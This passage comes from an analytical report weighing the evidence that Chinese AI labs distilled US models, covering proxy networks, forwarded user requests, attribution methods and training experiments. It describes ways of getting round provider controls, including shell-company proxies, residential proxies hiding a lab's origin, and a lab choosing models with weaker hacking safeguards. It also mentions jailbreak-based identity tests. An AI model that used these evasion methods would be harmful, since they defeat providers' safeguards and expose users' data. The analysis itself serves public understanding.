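According to Anthropic, SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that the agencies don't name, bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, which got them from applications and routing services that logged their users' exchanges. A buyer doesn't choose the questions, so it has to sort through a lot of trivial or repeated material. MiniMax allegedly set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the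 service exists to harvest conversations. That is plausible, though a company might hide its ownership of such a service simply because reselling Claude in China breaks Anthropic's rules.

Labs can also collect training data by forwarding their own customers' requests to another company's model. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over one ten-day period, presented the answers as Kimi's and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with requests from selected users of programming tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, which can be set up to run on DeepSeek's models. These users' sessions would have been useful for distillation because they consist of the kind of multi-step work in the median example.

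Xiaomi, which the agencies also don't name, allegedly used its own MiMo model to answer users and later replayed their saved sessions through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and then extended a free trial of MiMo to gather conversations it could replay. It suspects this partly because most of the replayed traffic arrived just as the trial was ending.

The people in these conversations had no reason to expect an American company to receive them. Anthropic says the replayed Xiaomi sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. Many of the sessions came through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, although Anthropic has no indication that Americans' data was exposed. An engineer who thought they were using Kimi revealed working passwords or keys from several large Chinese companies. DeepSeek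 allegedly passed on live credentials for a Russian government database.

Some of the people affected weren't users. One user, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, asked what appeared to be Kimi whether an individual was behaving abnormally, and supplied surveillance data on that individual from a camera archive in Chengdu. Moonshot allegedly sent the request to Claude.

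Each transfer leaves another copy of the data, potentially with the lab, the proxy operator and Anthropic, and perhaps in a data set for sale. If the student model is trained on the text, it may memorise an unusual string, such as a password, and repeat it to a stranger. Customers who don't know about the transfer won't know to ask for the data to be deleted or to change the password. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers, but thinks these practices probably violate privacy laws and the labs' own terms of service. Anthropic's investigation also reduced privacy, because Anthropic had to examine the contents of the request to describe the surveillance data. It shares intelligence from such cases with the authorities where it considers this appropriate.

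### Spotting bad answers and changing teachers

A lab that collects answers for weeks needs to know if they get worse. Ordinary quality control could provide much of the checking that the agencies describe as a way to detect countermeasures. The lab can mix in questions to which it already knows the answers, send the same prompt through two unrelated accounts and compare the replies, or train a small student model on each new batch to see whether it still improves. These checks can't show that a provider altered the answers on purpose, because a dishonest proxy or a faulty update could have the same effect. The lab may not care about the cause, since it would want to discard the batch and switch to another route either way.

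Small changes are much harder to notice than large ones. Suppose a teacher normally solves 80% of a lab's test questions. With 400 questions, chance alone typically moves the result by about 2 percentage points, so the lab could easily detect a fall to 70% but couldn't distinguish a fall to 79% from chance. It would need roughly 6,400 questions to have a reasonable chance of detecting the smaller fall, but a change that small might do little damage to the student.

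A lab with stored prompts and automatic checks can also switch to a new teacher model quickly. When MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, it could have sent its old tasks to the new model, run the same tests on the answers and replaced the weaker records in its training set. Anthropic says MiniMax had not yet released the model it was training, so better answers could still have gone into it. The rest of the traffic may have stayed on the old model because some accounts lacked access to the new one, or because MiniMax wanted to compare the two before switching fully.

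Anthropic says that Z.AI first tried to collect hacking solutions from Fable, but gave up because Fable's safeguards against cyber misuse were spoiling the results. Z.AI's employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another US lab's leading model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Strong safeguards on a provider's best model may therefore do little to stop a distiller who can get good enough answers from an older one.

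## What evidence is there for the accusations?

Nearly all the public evidence comes from the accusers. The NSA, CISA and FBI list models, dates and abilities but reveal little about how they know. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report what they saw on their own systems. Outside researchers have looked for traces of American models in Chinese ones, mostly in early 2025, before the largest of the alleged campaigns.

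### What the agencies published

In their account of the six companies, the agencies publish no request logs, sample prompts, account names or network addresses, and don't explain how they connected the activity to a particular company. The only source they cite there is DeepSeek's technical report, for the company's training cost.

Hacking advisories usually include more evidence that companies can check. Two weeks earlier, the FBI, the NSA and US Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF) had published a 36-page document on a China-linked hacking group (FBI, NSA and CNMF, 2026). It includes indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses, that defenders can look for in their own records. A company that finds one has partly confirmed the warning. The list of model names in the distillation advisory doesn't allow this. OpenAI knows when it released GPT-5, but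 it can't use the list to find the accounts that DeepSeek allegedly used.

The agencies may have given the providers such details privately, and they have good reasons not to publish them. A lab that learned which piece of metadata had exposed it would remove that piece next time, and the NSA rarely reveals how it collects intelligence. But this means the public has to take the agencies' word for the central facts. Press coverage doesn't change this. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) states as fact that the six companies extracted billions of tokens, but its source is the advisory. It also lists ten ATLAS categories into which the agencies sorted the techniques, which explain how such a campaign works but don't help establish which company ran one.

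The agencies may have taken Moonshot's model list from a list of the models that its internal routing system could reach. This is a guess, but it would explain the duplicates and the inclusion of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. OpenAI gives that model away and doesn't serve it through its own API, so its records could hardly have shown Moonshot using it. The list also includes "Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking" and "Nano Banana", the kind of labels that aggregators and transfer stations give the models they offer. If the guess is right, it would weaken the charge, because a company can have access to a model without using it to produce training data. DeepSeek's list of abilities is more suggestive of training, because entries such as "API rule-driven tasks" and "Writing using CoT drafts" read like the names of data sets or internal projects.

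The agencies also don't rate their confidence in their claims. They state the distillation as fact and describe the Chinese government as "likely" aware of it. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysts, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%. Analysts normally add a separate rating of low, moderate or high confidence to cover the quality of their sources.

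### What did the Chinese government know?

The agencies make the claim about the Chinese government's awareness twice. In the summary, it concerns the six companies' extraction of data. In the attribution section, they make the broader claim that the Chinese AI sector "has turned to a comprehensive distillation strategy", likely with the government's knowledge.

Both versions concern only what officials knew. A government can know about a practice without approving of it, paying for it or ordering it. CyberScoop went further than the agencies' wording when it described the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by leaders in Beijing. If the agencies used "likely" in the standard sense, they also allowed a 20% to 45% chance that the government didn't know.

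The agencies don't specify which Chinese officials knew about the distillation, or when. The claim is almost trivially true for the last months of the period, because OpenAI and Anthropic had made their accusations by February 2026 and the State Department ordered a formal complaint to Beijing in April, so Chinese officials had at least heard the charge. It would be much more significant if they had known in late 2024, when DeepSeek's campaign allegedly began.

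The agencies offer no specific evidence that Chinese officials knew about the distillation at any date, though the circumstantial case is reasonable. Transfer stations advertise on Taobao, the state watches the Chinese internet closely, and officials have good reason to ask the country's leading AI companies how they build their models. The NSA may also have intercepted communications that it won't discuss. However, an official could easily know that programmers buy access to Claude without knowing that a lab trains on its answers.

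Some of Anthropic's findings suggest that parts of the Chinese state did not know where their data was going. Engineers building a case management system for a city's police used DeepSeek, which allegedly forwarded their requests to Claude. Their tool compared people's movements with police records by national ID number. Surveillance data from a user with likely military links allegedly reached Anthropic the same way, through Kimi. It is hard to believe that anyone responsible for this work would have knowingly accepted this. Officials elsewhere, for instance in a ministry that deals with AI policy, may still have known, and officials could have known about distillation but not about the forwarding. But the findings fit poorly with a campaign under close state supervision.

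### What the American labs disclosed

Anthropic has published by far the most detailed figures. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it wrote about Alibaba to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Reuters reports that the letter cited almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 September, two days after the advisory, Anthropic described campaigns by seven Chinese labs. The daily averages below are calculated from its figures.

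| Company | Disclosure | Period counted | Exchanges (at least) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not stated | 150,000 | – |
| Moonshot AI | February | Not stated | 3.4 million | – |
| MiniMax | February | Not stated | 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | September | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
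| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | September | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| SenseTime, MiniMax | September | Not stated | No count | – |

According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House select committee on China in a February memo that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' answers. News reports of the memo added that the employees had hidden their origin with third-party routers and written code to collect the answers automatically. Those reports did not include the number of exchanges.

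Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers and misuse of Google's products, also published a report that month. It described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to get Gemini to reveal its full reasoning. The prompts told Gemini to reason in the user's language, and Google inferred that someone wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Alibaba's alleged operation would have sent that many requests in under an hour at its peak.

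Google didn't name a company or country behind the campaign, so the 100,000 prompts are not evidence against any of the six companies. It wrote that such attempts came from private companies and researchers around the world. Uren lists Google with OpenAI and Anthropic as having blamed Chinese companies in February, but Axios attributes that accusation only to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic also had policy goals. It used the February announcement to argue for export controls on chips, and Uren reports that in its letter to the senators it urged Washington to "penalize bad behavior" by Chinese labs. It therefore had a reason to report the largest numbers it could defend. But Alibaba's shares trade in New York, and a company that knowingly gave Congress false figures about it would be taking a serious legal risk. Anthropic seems more likely to have exaggerated in how it counted than to have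 invented the figures.

### Do the numbers fit together?

Anthropic's two counts for Alibaba differ by a factor of five, but they cover different periods. The letter covers 45 days and the September report covers 92, with an overlap from 1 May to 5 June. The overlap can account for at most the letter's 28.8 million exchanges, which leaves at least 122 million for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. This is below the peak of nearly 3 million, so the counts could both be right. If they are, Alibaba more than tripled its daily activity just after Anthropic complained to the Senate. But Anthropic may instead have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter, in which case the increase was smaller.

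The account numbers are harder to reconcile. The letter cited almost 25,000 accounts. In September Anthropic described two main pools of accounts but gave a size only for the first, which had nearly 5,000. The second pool may have held most of the rest, or the earlier figure may include many accounts that Alibaba used only briefly.

Anthropic also wrote that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Alibaba released the first Qwen 3.5 models in mid-February 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the older of the two models the campaign allegedly targeted. The data Anthropic counted is from May to July, so it can only have gone into later versions. Either the campaign began well before May, or it contributed little to the original Qwen 3.5.

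In February, Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total for the three labs. It later attributed 80 times as many to DeepSeek over two weeks in July. DeepSeek may have expanded its campaign, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising it. The February figure matters more for the agencies' case, because they date DeepSeek's activity to late 2024 through mid-2025. If Anthropic saw most of what DeepSeek did on Claude before February 2026, DeepSeek took rather little from Claude in the period the agencies focus on most. It could still have taken much more from GPT.

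Anthropic's counts add up to more than 200 million exchanges. At a thousand tokens each, those would come to 200 billion tokens, more than the agencies' "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" suggests. The agencies may have worded this loosely or relied on older figures. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a lab learned. At a hundred requests per programming task, 151 million exchanges would be only about 1.5 million tasks, and some of the requests were for ordinary engineering work that Alibaba wanted done.

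#### Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The agencies' account differs most from Anthropic's on the best-known charge, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic is best placed to know, and its September report covers Moonshot's activity from May to July, just before and after K3's release. But its account of Moonshot never mentions Fable, and describes requests that went overwhelmingly to Opus.

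Anthropic also wrote that only one of its misuse cases, an "illicit distillation case", involved Fable or the related Mythos models. It names Fable only in the case of Z.AI, which tried to distil Fable's hacking skills and gave up. That case is probably the one Anthropic meant, which would mean it did not report finding that Moonshot distilled Fable 5.

The agencies could still be right. Moonshot could have reached Fable 5 through a cloud company, where Anthropic sees less, or bought transcripts from a reseller. The government may have intelligence from inside Moonshot, or Anthropic may have left the matter out at the government's request. Still, it is surprising that Anthropic, the alleged victim, didn't confirm the accusation when it wrote at length about Moonshot two days after the advisory. Anthropic's September report also gave the sceptical researchers in Shen's July article no reason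 to change their minds.

The charge against StepFun has even less public support. Anthropic hasn't named StepFun in any of its three disclosures, although the agencies list four Claude models that StepFun allegedly distilled. OpenAI's memo concerned DeepSeek. None of these disclosures covers Grok, which the agencies list among the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly distilled, so the agencies must have had other sources for these parts of the advisory. Elsewhere they may be repeating what the labs told them, since Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities. Readers therefore can't assume that the agencies and Anthropic are independent sources where they agree.

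### How Anthropic identified the labs

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with "high confidence". For the three in February, it relied on network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. These methods are used to link many accounts to one operator and, separately, to identify that operator.

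Anthropic saw DeepSeek's alleged accounts send identical patterns of requests in coordinated timing and share payment methods. Alibaba's alleged accounts added the same fixed instruction to every request. Thousands of unrelated customers would be very unlikely to do either by chance. But a shared reseller could produce some of these patterns, because it may pay for all its accounts in the same way and spread every customer's requests among them. In February Anthropic described one proxy network that controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

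This means Anthropic could overcount requests even when it identifies the right company. If a lab sends 60% of the requests in a proxy network, and students and programmers send the rest, attributing the whole network to the lab overstates its activity by two-thirds. Anthropic noticed requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in Alibaba's accounts, but it hasn't said whether it subtracted them from Alibaba's total.

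Identifying the operator requires evidence specific to one company. Network addresses are weak evidence because residential proxies hide the sender's real address, and an address belonging to Alibaba's cloud business could be used by any of its many customers. Metadata is better evidence, and it led Anthropic to individual staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. A match could be false, or a rival could in theory plant the details, but both seem unlikely across a large campaign. A more realistic error is mistaking an employee's own use of Claude for distillation by the employer. Anthropic attributes the Alibaba case to "operators affiliated with Alibaba", which could also include a contractor.

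Anthropic also checked its attribution to MiniMax by comparing the timing of the activity with the company's public product plans. This comparison is useful confirmation but couldn't identify MiniMax by itself, because Chinese labs release models so often that almost any burst of activity will come shortly before someone's launch.

The content of the requests may be the best evidence. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs, which is work a provider normally can't see. Alibaba also used Claude on its systems for developing models, which may be how Anthropic knows which versions of Qwen benefited. If Anthropic has the training code, its case is much stronger than one based on counts of accounts.

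Little of this material is public. Anthropic wrote in its February announcement that it wanted to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but the only prompt it printed was an approximation of those it had seen. In September it listed web domains and a network address for a fake dating network so that others could look for them, but it published no such list for the distillation campaigns. Outsiders can judge whether Anthropic's methods are sensible but can't repeat them.

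Anthropic could easily test the allegation that Moonshot forwards Kimi users' requests to Claude. It could send Kimi a question containing a unique random phrase and look for that phrase in Claude's traffic a few seconds later. A match would almost certainly mean that the request came from Moonshot's service. Anthropic hasn't said whether it tried this.

### Traces in the models themselves

Evidence from the finished models wouldn't depend on anyone's logs, and the simplest kind is a model identifying itself as another company's model. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users found that it often called itself ChatGPT. The AI researcher Lucas Beyer got that answer in five of eight attempts. PC Format's *"Wydestylowali Fable 5". Biały Dom oskarża Chińczyków o kradzież technologii Anthropic* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had introduced itself as Claude.

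A model's claim to be another company's chatbot is weaker evidence of distillation than it looks, because a model can learn to do this from chatbot conversations on the web. In December 2023, Google's Gemini told some users who wrote in Chinese that it was a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, but hardly anyone thinks Google built Gemini by distilling Baidu's model.

A model calling itself Claude is weak evidence that it was distilled from Claude. Suppose that 90% of models distilled from Claude sometimes call themselves Claude, and that 40% of other recent models do. Someone who began with even odds that a model was distilled should raise the probability to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69%, after seeing it call itself Claude. These percentages are invented, but the second will be well above zero for any famous model. A model giving its own name correctly also proves little, because a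 careful distiller can remove "Claude" from the training data.

*Distillation Quantification for Large Language Models*, a January 2025 paper by Sunbowen Lee and colleagues, used jailbreaks to make models contradict their stated identity, and separately measured how closely their answers resembled GPT-4o's. Most of the well-known models it tested seemed to be heavily distilled, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions. Models from Z.AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek contradicted their stated identity most often. The researchers were a largely Chinese group with no obvious reason to help Washington, so this is some of the better independent evidence. However, the paper covers models from 2024, while the agencies date Alibaba's campaign to late 2025 and Z.AI's to 2026.

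Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, trained classifiers to recognise the styles of several model families. In March 2025 it reported that they assigned 74.2% of DeepSeek R1's texts to OpenAI. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the classifiers found no matching family for 99.3% of the texts, which Copyleaks took as a sign of independent training. But Microsoft had openly trained Phi-4 on large amounts of synthetic text, much of it from OpenAI's models, so the test missed a known case of distillation. The R1 result is also hard to interpret, because a stylistic match might come from distillation, from web text or from similar training methods.

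After DeepSeek updated R1 on 28 May 2025, Sam Paech, who develops the EQ-Bench language model tests, compared the words and phrases that different models overuse. Paech found that the new R1 wrote less like OpenAI's models and more like Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and suggested that DeepSeek had switched its source of synthetic data. The agencies later listed a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models they accuse DeepSeek of distilling, for the same period. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been public for only about two months when R1 was updated, so the web contained little of its writing for DeepSeek to collect by accident. Paech's analysis was informal, and styles can converge for other reasons, but this is probably the best match between outside evidence and a specific entry in the advisory.

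The same reasoning would be a good way to test the charge about K3. Fable 5 had been available only briefly when Moonshot released K3, so accidental copying from the web would be an unlikely explanation if K3 resembled Fable 5 much more closely than it resembled older Claude models.

Anthropic could run a stronger test on any open-weight model, because it has the prompts and answers from the suspected accounts. For each logged prompt $x_i$, let $a_i$ be the answer that the account received and $b_i$ a new answer that the same version of Claude writes to the same prompt. If $q$ is the probability that the suspected student model gives to a text, Anthropic could compute

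$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\ln q(a_i \mid x_i) - \ln q(b_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

over $N$ prompts. Both answers come from Claude, so they share its style, and a student that had merely absorbed that style from the web should find them equally probable on average. $D$ would then be close to zero. If the lab trained the student on the logged answers, the student should find those slightly more probable, and with hundreds of thousands of prompts even a small difference would stand out from chance.

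A clearly positive result would be strong evidence that the lab trained on those exact answers, although it could have bought them from whoever ran the accounts. A result near zero would prove less, since the lab might have rewritten the answers, used only a few or used Claude only as a grader. Neither Anthropic's reports nor the agencies' account of the six companies includes such a test.

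## How much do the Chinese models owe to distillation?

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of how the six companies develop AI. They infer this from "the sheer scale of these campaigns and their sophistication". Scale and sophistication are evidence of how much the companies wanted the data, but they don't measure how much the data improved their models. The companies may also have collected so much data simply because it was cheap.

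A better test would be how much worse the Chinese models would be, or how much later they would have appeared, without American outputs. Nobody has published such a measurement. *America First*, by mtslive in the summer of 2026, lists the share of a foreign release that derives from US models among the AI statistics worth having. The available evidence comes from the labs' training reports, experiments on smaller models, and the timing of releases.

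### Which parts of training can a teacher replace?

A developer first pre-trains a model on trillions of tokens of general text, then fine-tunes it on examples, then applies reinforcement learning. Answers from Claude or GPT can't replace much of the pre-training. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 96% of the computing time it reported for the model. Even 200 billion tokens from Claude would have added only 1.4% to that text.

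But a small amount of data can matter a great deal late in training. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took less than 0.2% of V3's computing time, yet they turned a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions.

*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, by Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, is the most detailed public analysis of what distillation adds. Lambert says labs mainly use distillation in fine-tuning and in "midtraining", the stage just before fine-tuning, when developers train the model on higher-quality data. The distilled datasets contain on the order of a million prompts with good answers. Lambert considers them especially useful when a lab moves into a field where the US models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. The lab then still has to generate and filter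 more data of its own and do a lot of reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning is hard to replace with distillation because the student model has to learn from its own attempts, not another model's answers. Generating those attempts takes up most of the computing in this stage. The stage has also grown. In December 2025 DeepSeek reported that its post-training budget for V3.2 exceeded 10% of its pre-training budget, compared with a fraction of a percent for the original V3. Lambert therefore expects distillation to matter less over time.

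In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) goes further and calls the effect "oversold". Beren works at Zyphra, an American AI company that also distils other models, so he has practical experience but also a reason to defend the technique. He argues that distilled data mostly gives reinforcement learning a starting point. The hard part, in his view, is building varied practice tasks that can be graded reliably and that a model can't cheat on, which labs have to learn to do themselves.

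Anthropic's September findings weaken that last step. Alibaba allegedly used Claude to help build its reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises) and to research new model designs. Z.AI allegedly had Claude write training tasks, solutions and tests. American models may have helped with the work that Beren considers most important. Using Claude as an engineer is different from copying its answers, so the agencies' claim is stronger if "distillation" includes such help than if it means only training on outputs.

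How the labs use their computing power suggests that they do a lot of original work. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), MiniMax and Z.AI use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. A company that mainly copied answers would need fewer experiments, although working out how to use another model's answers also takes some experimentation.

### What a student gains in experiments

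DeepSeek itself ran one of the clearest tests. After training R1, it fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated with R1. It separately trained one of these models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, by reinforcement learning alone. The table compares the results on a hard mathematics contest for American school students (AIME 2024), a broader set of competition problems (MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

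| Model | Parameters | How it learned to reason | AIME | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 671 billion | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| R1 | 671 billion | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen | 32 billion | R1's answers | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
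| Qwen | 7 billion | R1's answers | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen | 1.5 billion | R1's answers | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 26 points higher on AIME after distillation from R1 than after reinforcement learning, and distillation took far less computation. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough for this kind of distillation. Without a teacher model, a developer would need several times as much pre-training to get the same GPQA scores, and multiple orders of magnitude more to get the same MATH scores. This large difference between the two tests is a reason not to rely on either one as a measure of general ability.

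The top row of the table supports the sceptics, because R1-Zero had no teacher and still scored higher than every student. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. R1-Zero is much larger than the Qwen students, and the accused companies' flagship models are also large, so the students' gains may overstate what a teacher would add to a model like Kimi K3.

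The same paper also provides good evidence that a little reasoning data helps a lot. After DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base model on several thousand example chains of thought, the model scored 59.0% on AIME. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%. If 15.6% is a fair starting point for both routes, the examples provided well over half of the total improvement. The preprint lists cleaned-up answers from R1-Zero among the sources for these examples, along with answers from other, unnamed models that DeepSeek prompted. A lab without R1-Zero could get a similar start by extracting reasoning from Claude.

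#### Combining the two methods

A newer experiment produced almost the opposite ranking. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained each of a range of small open-weight models on the same mathematics questions, either by reinforcement learning or on a teacher's answers. The teacher was usually a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Distillation did worse than reinforcement learning for every student except a Qwen model specialised in mathematics.

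The strength of the teacher probably explains much of the difference. R1 was far more capable than the Qwen models DeepSeek trained on its answers, whereas a student can learn much less from a 14-billion-parameter teacher. Chinese labs distilling Opus are somewhere in between, because their own models are already good.

For students of up to 3 billion parameters, Javaheri and colleagues also tried distillation followed by reinforcement learning, and this beat either method alone. Their explanation depends on the difference between a model's usual accuracy and what it can manage in several attempts. If a model solves a question with probability $p$ each time, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

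$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose one model always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, while another has a 40% chance of solving any question on each attempt. The first is more accurate on a single attempt, but with eight attempts per question it still solves only half, while the second solves about 98% at least once. Since reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on, the second model has much more room to improve. In the experiments, distillation made the student models more like the second one by raising the number of questions they could sometimes solve. Reinforcement learning then made them solve those questions reliably.

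This is good evidence that a capable lab would want both distilled data and reinforcement learning, and that distilled data is more useful to a lab with strong reinforcement learning than a test straight after fine-tuning would suggest. The experiments cover only mathematics and models hundreds of times smaller than the accused companies' best, so we can't use them to estimate how much Kimi or GLM benefited. Guo and colleagues' results do show that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning works at 671 billion parameters, though the examples they used may have come mostly from DeepSeek's own model.

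### Is the effect big enough to be the "core"?

Epoch AI "weakly" guesses that distillation lets a lab reach a broad range of capabilities with several times less computing power. One of its examples is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. The developers made other improvements too, so Epoch treats the factor of six as an upper bound on the gain from distillation. It doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.AI combined.

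A several-fold saving would still be a very large benefit. Just Security cites a similar Brookings Institution view that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs get close to the US frontier with far less computing power. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, worries that the benefits accumulate, arguing that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of US models they distil (CNAS, 2026).

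The labs allegedly took enough data for such gains, since Anthropic says it found significant improvements with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. Just after Anthropic's February accusations, Lambert estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion. Lambert thought this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, but would not call it crucial. More data also doesn't guarantee a better model, since researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher's answers makes a model worse.

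Lambert dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible for V4, its next big model. Whether they were negligible depends partly on their length. At 25,000 tokens each, they would total 3.75 billion tokens, close to Epoch's estimate of what it takes to distil R1. But many of the requests were for grading or politically safe answers, which would teach a model much less about reasoning. Anthropic's much larger count for July 2026 is not negligible on any assumption, but that activity came three months after V4's release, so it could not have contributed to V4 or the earlier models that made DeepSeek famous.

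#### What the timing shows

Chinese labs have trailed American releases by four to 14 months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and that speed seems to support the agencies. However, the timing of the gap's narrowing doesn't fit the agencies' account. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from another Washington think tank, tracks the gap with an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025.

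Most of the catching up therefore came before the campaigns' alleged start in late 2024, and the gap widened during their first year. However, some earlier distillation may have gone undetected, and the gap might have widened more without distillation. SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, accepts that benchmarks can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of copying.

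Kimi K3 came out only 37 days after Fable 5, scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and Fable 5 was off the market for part of that time. Copying Fable 5 can hardly be the main reason K3 comes close to it on benchmarks. Lambert concludes from the timeline that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on K3 as a teacher, which contradicts the agencies. This conclusion rests on a judgement about how long training takes rather than on Moonshot's records, and Moonshot could still have used Fable 5 in late fine-tuning. Older Claude models are more plausible teachers because they had been available for much longer.

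By December 2026 Chinese models had slipped in at least one prominent ranking. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a commentary by a Chinese AI entrepreneur, reports that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth on Artificial Analysis's index with 47 points, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. US providers had been making distillation harder, but the drop is only weak evidence that Chinese labs depended on it. Artificial Analysis had just replaced many of its tests with harder ones, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version. Moonshot also released K3.1 Pro in October, before OpenAI introduced improved protections with GPT-6.2 Astra. Models that Chinese labs train entirely under the new restrictions will be a much better test.

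#### Could the labs manage without it?

Even a large benefit from distillation would not be "core" if the labs could replace American outputs fairly easily. Beren points out that US labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of experts who could do the same. He suspects that Chinese labs prefer to distil because it is vastly cheaper and less trouble. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from the newsletter Interconnected (unrelated to Lambert's), predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback and would hurt the independent labs most. By that reasoning, Moonshot would suffer more than Alibaba, which can draw data from its large business.

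Open-weight models are another substitute. Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and OpenThoughts researchers trained better student models with Alibaba's QwQ-32B as the teacher than with R1, although R1 had the higher scores. A lab can run QwQ on its own chips and read all of its reasoning without breaking anyone's terms of use. A substitute would be harder to find for the most difficult programming work, where Claude has been clearly ahead.

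tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, call distillation's influence on Chinese capabilities "plausibly significant", and that seems about right. It probably gave Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Z.AI a real advantage in programming and agentic work, and saved them money and time. There is much less reason to think that it was the core of their development, and for R1 the public evidence points the other way. The agencies apply one description to six companies that have very different resources and allegedly collected very different amounts of data.

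### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The agencies call this figure "misleading" because it omits "the true cost" of distilled data. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.788 million hours of work on Nvidia H800 chips and assumes that an hour's rental costs $2:

$$2.788 \text{ million hours} \times \$2 = \$5.576 \text{ million}$$

DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so this figure is an estimate of what renting the chips would have cost. The report states that the figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries.

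The chip hours are believable. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations in pre-training at $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, so

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

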